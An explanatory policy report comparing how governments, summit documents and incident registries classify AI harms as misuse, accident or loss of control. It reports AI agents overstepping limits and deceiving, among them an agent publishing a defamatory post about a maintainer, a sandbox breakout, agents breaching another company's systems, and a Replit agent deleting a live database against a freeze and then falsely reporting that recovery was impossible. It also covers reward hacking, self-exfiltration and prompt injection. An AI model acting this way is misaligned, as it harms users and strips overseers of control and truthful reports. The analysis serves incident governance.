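# How governments sort AI incidents into misuse, accident and loss of control, and what gets misfiled

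## What the three labels mean and the questions that separate them

Governments, regulators and public registries classify harmful events involving artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as misuse, accident or loss of control. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately used an AI system to cause. An accident is harm that an AI system causes without its users or makers intending it. Loss of control is a state in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official risk lists often use "malicious use" for misuse and "malfunction" for accident. The label matters because it affects whether investigators look for a culprit, a defect or a way to stop the system, and many recent events could call for all three.

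In one such event, in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or posting to websites, to complete a task.) Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, looked up information about him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The episode is *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public registry of AI harms, and its editors list the agent's deployer as unknown.

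The agent's operator came forward soon afterwards, still anonymous, and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduced the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his site, The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions with some version of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The agent's personality file contained lines such as "Don't stand down", and the default version of that file includes text inviting the agent to rewrite it.

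Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an agent. In the first case, he could not tell how much of the combative file the operator had written and how much the agent had added.

The blog post would read the same whether the incident was misuse, an accident or loss of control. If the operator ordered the post, it was misuse. If the operator gave the agent belligerent instructions and then stopped paying attention, it was a careless accident. If the agent edited its own instructions until it was ready to attack people, with nobody watching, loss of control is at least arguable, although the operator could have switched the agent off but left it running for six days.

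### Capability, propensity and autonomy

Arguments over a case like this often confuse different properties of the system, such as capability and propensity, none of which settles the label. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of who directs it or whether it ever does it. Propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes the two by where they show. Capability shows under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, while propensity shows in ordinary deployment.

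The attack on Shambaugh is evidence of capability on nearly any account of what happened, since an agent was able to research a stranger and write a thousand hostile words about him. It is evidence of propensity only if the operator told the truth. Shambaugh thought the distinction mattered less to potential victims than to researchers, because if an agent can drift into such behaviour, someone could also easily elicit it on purpose.

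Autonomy is the share of a task that a system carries out without human decisions. It is the property most often mistaken for proof of lost control, because a long stretch of unsupervised work looks like a system out of control. But the degree of autonomy doesn't show who chose the goal. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recalls a case in which people directed and oversaw Anthropic's model Claude while it executed most of the operations by itself. It also recalls a test in which Claude broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it, after a simulated user explicitly told it to. Because Claude was following an instruction, the breakout is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

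### Incident, hazard and near miss

A separate set of terms covers whether any harm occurred. The standard reference is *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The paper starts by separating actual harm, which covers incidents, serious incidents and disasters, from potential harm, which covers hazards and serious hazards.

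The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human or other legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Because "use or malfunction" covers both misuse and accidents, calling an event an incident doesn't specify its cause.

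A near miss is an event that almost caused an incident, so the term is narrower than "hazard". An agent with unlimited access to a company's bank accounts is a hazard as soon as somebody installs it. A near miss occurs if the agent orders a large transfer to the wrong account and a bank clerk catches the mistake.

Registries and laws draw these lines in different places. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions and finds that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and "near harm" events, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act use the word "incident" only for harm that has happened. It also finds no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses like those in older high-risk industries. Some of the difference between two registries' totals will therefore come from what each one counts as an incident. Shambaugh's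 case went into the AI Incident Database easily as an alleged harm, but damage to one man's reputation fits awkwardly on the OECD's list, probably under violation of rights.

### The misuse and accident pair, and the structural objection

The division of AI risk into misuse and accident predates the current generation of systems. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) already described it as the prevailing approach in the field. People who worked on misuse worried about faked video and drones carrying explosives. They drew lessons from biotechnology and discussed whether researchers should publish everything they found. People who worked on accidents worried about failures such as a self-driving car misreading the road, and looked to machine-learning engineers for systems that humans could inspect and that would not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions.

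Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that the split between misuse and accident had been useful. But they objected that both categories stop at the last link in the chain of causes, the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and that policy then addresses only that link. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. They distinguished the three by what would have to change to prevent the harm. In a misuse case, it would be the malicious person's motives or access. In an accident case, it would be the engineer's care or competence. In a structural case, replacing any single person leaves the risk roughly the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than which event set it off.

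In some of their examples, technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. On one reading of 1914, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped spread the war even though the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if it helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, because a state that fears for its arsenal has a reason to escalate early. The fighting that followed need not involve any AI.

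Structural pressures can also shape an AI system, as they did before an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision software, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

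The objection has held up well, but it does not produce a clean third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, says that structural risk overlaps with both misuse and accident, and that limiting the term to cases where structure is "especially important" leaves its boundary vague. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk), one reader took the argument to mean that a negligent disaster is neither misuse nor accident but something in between. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" already carries blame when a company has put a product on the market, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. He thought "structural" was the label that seemed to clear people of blame.

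People use "accident" in both senses, so an official who writes the word in a report cannot assume readers will know which one is meant. Structure is easier to treat as a possible cause of a misuse or an accident than as a separate category.

### How much control has to go

Loss of control is the least settled of the three labels. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from open sources, quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". The study treats a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails as technically a loss of control, while others reserve the term for catastrophes.

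Stix and colleagues looked for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could use, but did not find one. Most definitions describe people losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in an AI system. Writers disagree about how capable the system must be (some require superintelligence, others only a "sufficiently capable machine"), whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can ever get it back. Older industries did not supply a usable definition either. Loss of control can mean a skid in a car, a departure from the flight path in aviation, and a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source in the nuclear sector.

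The review then focused on two definitions that large groups of experts had negotiated, and found that these also conflict. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers events that already happen, such as when OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and no product on the market at the time came close to that. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader than either definition because it includes any system that acts against its operators' instructions or outside the scope they intended.

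Stix and colleagues ranked degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) instead of giving a single definition.

| Degree | What it covers | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between that sum and existential catastrophe |
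| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

The $1.4 billion threshold is the $1 billion that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to mark a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The team reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict. None fell below the threshold, so the team inferred that deviations, including Operator's purchase, are not really loss of control.

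That inference relies on which scenarios researchers choose to write, and people who write disaster scenarios seldom write small ones. The two axes are also less independent than they look, because the team used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues present the boundaries as aids to intuition. They concede that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, and that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

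Other writers divide loss of control differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects several distinctions from the literature. These separate active loss, where a system undermines human control, from passive loss, where people stop exercising it; intentional from unintentional loss; and a quick takeover from a slow build-up. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the Safety Report's newer wording, under which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible", and then divides the costly cases into "adversarial" and "accidental". "Accidental loss of control" combines two of the three labels, and covers cases such as many agents interacting faster than anyone can supervise them.

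Counts of loss of control incidents depend heavily on the definition used. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding, recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The newspaper describes these as reports of systems escaping users' control, lying and ignoring instructions. Under the threshold in the *Playbook*, the July count would be zero unless one of the incidents did damage on the order of a billion dollars. In September 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the main risk factors for loss of control had combined in one event, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came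 together* (2026). This is a weaker finding than that loss of control had occurred.

### Four questions

The labels overlap and their definitions change, so it helps to establish the facts of a case before choosing a label. Four questions cover most of the facts that matter.

1. Who asked for the harmful act? It may be a user, an outside attacker, the operator (whoever runs the system and sets its task and limits), or nobody.
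2. Did the system cross a limit that its operator had set?
3. What harm followed, and to whom?
4. Whose decision, or whose failed safeguard, made it possible?

Misuse depends almost entirely on the first question. An accident requires some harm (the third question) that nobody wanted (the first). Loss of control usually involves a yes to the second question, and also depends on whether people could still steer or stop the system. The US agencies' October 2026 definition of a control incident combines the first two questions, covering significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach an operator's limits. The second question can be hard to answer when the limit is vague. For example, MJ Rathbun's personality file encouraged it to push back, but a few lines later had a rule against being "an asshole".

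No label corresponds to the fourth question, which official language most easily omits. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) praises one sentence in the panel's preliminary report stating that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. He argues that much of the remaining text undermines it by relying on a definition of AI that leaves out humans. Accounts based on such a definition tend to omit facts like Uber's disabled brake.

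The four answers can differ within a single incident, as in this invented case. A letting agency uses an AI agent to chase unpaid rent and forbids it to contact anyone but the tenant. A landlord with access to the system tells the agent to frighten one tenant until she pays, and it sends her a string of threats. When her email address stops working, the agent finds her employer and writes to him about the debt, which neither the landlord nor the agency had asked it to do. She loses her job. The agency's staff try to halt the agent, but letters it has already scheduled keep going out for two days. Months earlier, a manager had removed the step in which a person approved each letter, because a rival agency was charging less.

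The threats are misuse, because the landlord asked for them. The letter to the employer is an accident, because nobody intended it, and it also broke the agency's rule. For two days the staff could not reliably stop the system, which counts as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU code but falls far short of the Safety Report's definition. The manager's decision made all of this easier, and the rival's prices contributed to that decision. The labels are also not always separate, since Stix and colleagues allow that misuse may be one way a system comes to malfunction or pursue the wrong goals. Sidhu and colleagues see no need for a registry to force a choice, because some classification schemes sort events by cause and others by harm, and a registry can use several at once.

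## How summit documents and national strategies divide AI risk

Much of the official vocabulary dates from the autumn of 2023, when the British government was preparing the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The agenda focused on two risks, misuse and loss of control. Governments and expert groups have since added categories and placed loss of control in different ones. The International AI Safety Report now classes it as a malfunction, the EU's code of practice as a systemic risk, and China's national framework as an ethical risk.

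In an invented case, a security firm tells an AI agent to test a client's network and to stay on the client's machines. The agent discovers that a supplier's server holds a useful password and breaks in to get it. Staff notice and stop the agent within an hour. The four questions from the previous section have fairly clear answers here: nobody asked for the break-in, the agent crossed a limit, the supplier was the victim, and the firm had no safeguard that would have blocked the agent. The official schemes still classify the case very differently.

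### Misuse and loss of control at Bletchley Park

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, from October 2023, divided the risks from the most capable general-purpose models into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The paper was background reading for the summit, and the government noted that it did not represent policy.

The British paper had no separate heading for accidents, so it covered them in other sections. It put a chatbot that suggests a toxic substance as medicine under societal harms. It put bias there too, but added that bias can be seen as an alignment problem, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients or recommended incorrect prescriptions appeared under loss of control, although most doctors would call a wrong prescription an accident. The paper treated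 these errors as an early step towards losing control, citing them as evidence that organisations already hand decisions to "misaligned" systems, often because these are cheaper than people or work at least as well.

False information fell under two headings, depending on intent. It counted as a societal harm if a chatbot invented a fact and users spread it in good faith, and as misuse if someone used the same chatbot for a propaganda campaign.

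The paper described two ways of losing control. People might hand over so many decisions that taking them back became too difficult or costly, or AI systems might actively work to increase their own influence. A system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from unintended goals, or from a bad actor who gave the system the goal of preserving itself or dismantled its safeguards. The paper's examples of bad actors were terrorists and people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. On this account, misuse is one possible cause of loss of control, so a single event could belong in both categories.

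Skill at cyberattacks also appeared twice, under misuse as a help to criminals and under loss of control as a way a system might acquire money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure. According to the document, experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, and many rated it very unlikely.

The summit had a narrower scope than the paper. The government's briefing, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed misuse and loss of control as its two areas of focus, and pointed to the OECD and other international bodies for work on other harms. Twenty-eight countries and the EU then agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

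That wording combines two separate questions, whether anyone meant harm and whether people kept control of the system. A hospital's diagnostic software can make a fatal error while staying fully under the hospital's control, and a saboteur can deliberately release a system that nobody can stop. The discussion paper could include both cases, but neither fits neatly into the declaration's pair. A later sentence in the declaration refers more broadly to serious harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional", which would at least cover the hospital's error.

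Under the declaration, the security firm's agent is plainly an unintended problem of control. The signatories also kept causes separate from subject areas. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where either cause might apply. But they did not commit to using this two-way division domestically, because each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

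Britain changed its emphasis in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

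All of the government's examples were misuse, and they no longer included bias, one of the societal harms in the 2023 paper. Loss of control was less prominent in the announcement than at Bletchley, but the institute did not abandon it, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The new name therefore reflects how ministers wanted to present the work more than which risks the institute studies.

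### Loss of control as a malfunction

The nations at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, which produced full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content, so the categories are the experts' own.

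The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks in both its 2025 and 2026 editions. Malicious use covers fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 edition counts unreliable systems, bias and loss of control as malfunctions, and the 2026 edition drops bias from that category. The 2025 edition also lists many systemic risks, including market concentration, privacy and the environment. The 2026 edition lists only labour markets and human autonomy.

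This arrangement gives accidents the heading they lacked in the British paper and treats loss of control as the extreme case of a system doing something nobody wanted. However, "malfunction" suggests that a machine has stopped working as designed, and people can lose control without that happening. If managers hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, every system may still be working as designed. The 2026 report covers some of this under human autonomy, which it counts as a systemic risk. A system that evades its overseers because a saboteur told it to has not malfunctioned either.

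Training makes the word "malfunction" even harder to apply. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 study of the Hugging Face breach by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, explains how training can produce goals that conflict with human intentions. One example is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Because the model is doing what its training rewarded, the flaw is in the training, and the model has malfunctioned only in a loose sense.

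Under the 2026 report's strict definition, the break-in would be a malfunction but not a loss of control, because the security firm stopped its agent within an hour. It would count as a reliability problem, the same category as factual errors by chatbots.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Casper and Mindermann (2026), was designed to accompany the International AI Safety Report and uses similar terms. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, made societal resilience a separate field of research because growing "misuse and malfunction incidents" had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. For policymakers, however, they arranged their priorities by subject, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models (which anyone can download)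 and loss of control.

The entry on loss of control concerns AI developers that use AI to automate their own safety and oversight work. A separate entry, "AI agents in the economy", covers agents in ordinary businesses. Its priorities include confining agents to contain their mistakes and being able to intervene while they run. The same runaway behaviour could therefore come under loss of control at an AI developer but under the agents entry at a security firm. The entry on cyberattacks has "misuse" in its title, so it is a poor fit for a break-in that nobody ordered.

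Casper and Mindermann describe the Consensus as a scientific document and "not a policy document", so it would be unfair to judge this research agenda by how well it classifies incidents. It does differ in one substantive way from the 2023 British paper, which called loss of control hypothetical. The Consensus describes behaviour that undermines control as already a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

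### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's list has more legal weight than any of these, because it helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. It forms part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four specified risks, whatever else they find:

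- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which means enabling "attacks or accidents" with such materials
- loss of control, in the broad sense quoted in the previous section
- cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers

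The EU calls all four "systemic", but it defines the word differently from the International AI Safety Report. In the report, systemic risks are broad social effects such as lost jobs, and loss of control is not one of them. In the AI Act, systemic risks are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Loss of control qualifies because of its size and reach. A person who compared the two documents by their headings would conclude that European officials and the report's experts disagree about the nature of loss of control, when much of the difference is in how they define "systemic".

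The list also mixes capabilities with a cause, as if they were alternatives. A model's capabilities make cyber offence, manipulation and weapons possible, usually for a person who seeks them. Loss of control concerns whether anyone is still directing the model, and it could cause a cyberattack or a manipulation campaign.

The preceding appendix already makes this distinction. It lists 14 capabilities, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and separately lists 10 propensities, including misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" and a tendency to collude with other AI systems. A third list covers a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and the number and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse it. An investigator could use these three lists to describe the security firm's agent quite well, as having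 offensive cyber skills, a tendency to disregard limits, access to tools and little supervision.

The four specified risks are less help, because the event partly fits two of them, cyber offence and loss of control, but doesn't clearly belong to either. The definition of cyber offence covers enabling large attacks, and its examples involve lowering barriers for malicious actors or making their operations more damaging, whereas this agent broke into one server and had no malicious user. Loss of control fits if the firm could not "reliably direct" the agent, but the firm did shut it down.

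This overlap does limited harm because the code uses the list to tell developers what to examine before and after they release a model. For that purpose, overlap only duplicates some work, whereas a gap could mean that nobody looks for a danger. The drafters also acknowledged that the broader types of risk behind the list overlap. But if officials used the four risks to count events, they could count a cyberattack by an uncontrolled agent twice, once, or not at all. The EU's reporting duties avoid some of this problem because they are based mainly on the resulting harm.

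The code's glossary combines the labels even more thoroughly. It defines "insider threats" to include disgruntled employees and industrial spies (misuse), models that copy themselves out of secure storage (loss of control), and accidental leaks (accident). Similarly, "(self-)exfiltration" covers the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. A security team has good reason to group these, because many of the same safeguards work against all of them. But an incident recorded only as "(self-)exfiltration" could be either a theft or an escape by the model.

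The list of four includes accidents only if they involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Hallucination and poor reliability appear instead among the propensities, and "major accidents" among the examples of wider risks that developers should consider.

### China and India

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, sorts risks by where they arise. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as unreliable output or flawed data. Application risks come from its use, including criminal use. Derivative risks are the wider consequences for society and ethics. The first version, published a year earlier, did not include this third class.

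The framework would mostly class an accident caused by a defective model as an inherent risk, and misuse as an application risk. It puts the prospect of AI escaping human control under ethics, within the derivative risks. This makes loss of control look remote from engineering, although preventing it is also one of the framework's general principles.

The framework also uses *shikong*, the Chinese word for loss of control, to describe people losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that other people would use the knowledge, which British officials would call misuse. Anyone who compared national strategies in translation by searching for "loss of control" would therefore count a misuse risk as agreement about runaway AI.

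The Chinese scheme would split the incident involving the security firm's agent between two classes. Whatever made the model ignore its limits is an inherent risk, while the break-in is an application risk in cyberspace. This split has some merit because it directs attention to more than one link in the causal chain, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the simple division into misuse and accident failed to do, but it is inconvenient for anyone who needs to record the incident under a single category.

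The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework lists misuse, accident, loss of control and systemic risk separately. It is the only scheme compared here that gives accident and loss of control a top-level category each.

Separating accidents from loss of control is useful as long as there is a rule for telling them apart. The security firm's agent caused harm that nobody intended, which makes the incident an accident, but it also acted outside its limits, which points to loss of control. Either a severity threshold or a rule allowing both labels would settle the matter. When the laboratory tested models under the framework, it grouped the tests differently, by what the models could do or tended to do. The test areas included cyber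 offence, persuasion, self-replication, deception and collusion. Like the EU, the laboratory needed one set of categories for explaining risk to policymakers and another for measuring it. The framework is a laboratory's proposal and does not bind Chinese companies.

India's AI Governance Guidelines, from November 2025, have six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The guidelines link loss of control to public order and safety and give it its own category, as the EU code does, but they have no category for accidents. The bias and transparency categories cover some unintended harm, but a diagnostic tool's wrong answer has no obvious category if the tool didn't discriminate against anyone or hide how it works.

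Two of the Indian categories also overlap, because malicious use is defined by intent and national security by what is under threat. A hostile government's cyberattack on a power grid fits both. The security firm's agent would probably fall under loss of control, mainly because no other category fits, although a brief break-in at one supplier poses little threat to public order.

### From attacks and failures to the White House accord

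In April 2024, under the Biden administration, the US Department of Homeland Security issued guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The guidelines divided the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The third category covered accidents. Loss of control had no category of its own, so it would have had to go there too.

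The scheme's strength was its category for attacks on AI, which most other lists include under another heading. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that a company's AI agent then reads and follows. The company is a victim even though its agent carried out the attack, and the attacker never had an account with the AI's developer. Calling this misuse is correct but can cast suspicion on the company as the agent's user. The British paper of 2023 discussed such attacks under cyber misuse, and the Singapore group placed them with agents in the economy.

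The scheme works less well for the security firm's agent, because the label depends on who reports the event. For the firm, it was a failure of design or implementation, but the supplier saw an intruder in its server and would reasonably have recorded an attack using AI. The guidelines are now mainly of historical interest, because they implemented an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

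Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Trump administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord sets out four layers of checks: internal controls, a company team that verifies them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. It covers who checks the models but largely does not sort harms by cause.

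The first layer comes closest to listing risks. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This clause describes the security firm's agent better than any category in the longer documents. Mascellino connects it to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

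The wording doesn't specify whose intention counts. If a criminal gets past a model's safeguards and makes it hack a bank, the criminal intended the hack but the developer did not. If the developer's intention is what counts, the clause covers that crime as well as an agent acting on its own, so misuse and loss of control fall under the same commitment. This may be an advantage in a promise to prevent harm, since a company cannot escape it by blaming the user, but it is a weakness when counting incidents. The definition that US agencies issued the following month is narrower because it covers only actions that nobody instructed.

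The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord's title could also mislead. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord uses the term for AI in general. Elsewhere, the term usually means AI that far surpasses people, and some definitions of loss of control apply only to systems of that kind. In US government documents after September 2026, the term does not indicate that a risk involves such a system.

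### How far the lists diverge

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* attempts to measure differences in how policies divide AI risk, and its results depend heavily on which documents it includes. Researchers from Stanford, Virginia Tech and other institutions read line by line through eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They found 314 distinct risks, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, and finally four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

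None of the four corresponds to misuse, accident or loss of control. The nearest match for an agent that exceeds its limits is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which the team placed under "operational misuses", alongside automated decision-making and advice in heavily regulated fields. Misuse in this sense means using a system where it should not run, or without enough supervision, even if there is no malice. The security firm's break-in would therefore count as misuse, with the firm at fault, although no one there wanted it.

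Company policies covered autonomous unsafe operation less often than standard computer security risks. The team grouped the 16 company documents into 13 sets, and only six explicitly discussed autonomous unsafe operation. Each of the three standard categories of computer security (the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems) appeared in more than ten.

The team's choice of documents accounts for part of that gap. For companies, it used acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they must not do and so describe misuse. It left out the policies in which developers say what they will do if their models become dangerously capable, where loss of control would be more likely to appear. The figure of 314 also depends on how finely companies and governments describe risks, so two governments with the same fears could produce lists of very different lengths.

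The survey reflects early 2024, before anyone had drafted the EU's code of practice and while the American executive order in the sample was still in force. Companies were already rewriting their policies. The team found that OpenAI had described security risks in detail in 2023 but only briefly in 2024.

The table lists the schemes by date. Where a document has no category for accidents or loss of control, the entry gives its closest category.

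| Document | Date | Top-level categories | Place of accident | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper | October 2023 | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control | No category; examples under societal harms and loss of control | Own category |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Intentional misuse; unintended issues of control | No category; partly covered by "unintentional" harm | One of the two categories |
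| US Homeland Security guidelines | April 2024 | Attacks using AI; attacks on AI; failures in design or implementation | Failures in design or implementation | No category; nearest is failures in design or implementation |
| AIR 2024 (academic survey) | 2024 | System and operational; content safety; societal; legal and rights-related | No top-level category | No top-level category; nearest is "autonomous unsafe operation", under operational misuses |
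| International AI Safety Reports | January 2025 and February 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Own category |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework | July 2025 | Misuse; accident; loss of control; systemic risk | Own category | Own category |
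| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Inherent; application; derivative | Mostly inherent risks | Derivative risks, under ethics |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | Malicious use; bias and discrimination; transparency failures; systemic risks; loss of control; national security | No category; partly bias and transparency failures | Own category |
| Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Policy areas by subject, such as cyber misuse, child safety and AI agents in the economy | No category; nearest is AI agents in the economy | Own policy area, tied to automated AI development |
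| White House accord | September 2026 | Four layers of checks, with no division by cause | No category | No category; nearest is the clause on "unintended" access |

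## A deleted company database and how incident registries code it

Governments wrote most of these schemes to describe risks in advance, whereas public registries classify past events, usually from press reports or social media posts. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the American company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. Four registries include the case, but they differ on what kind of event it was, whether the data was permanently lost, and how many incidents it counts as.

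### Nine days with Replit's agent

Replit sells a browser-based service in which customers describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code, which is known as "vibe coding". Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app for SaaStr this way. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology news site The Stack.

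On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had wiped the live database, which by SaaStr's account held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. He had declared a freeze on all changes in a directive file, which Analytics India Magazine quoted as "No more changes without explicit permission", and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran a command on the database anyway, after its queries came back empty. It later wrote that it had "panicked" and had assumed the command would be safe.

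The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could undo the damage because it had "destroyed all database versions". This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Two months earlier, Replit (2025) had announced a way to preview an app's earlier saved versions.

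SaaStr listed the missing safeguards. The most important was a separation between development and live data. The app used one database for both, so an agent experimenting with code could reach real records, and SaaStr conceded that nobody there had realised this. The freeze existed only as text because Replit's system had no way to enforce one. Lemkin also had no planning mode where he could discuss the app without the agent being able to change it, and the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

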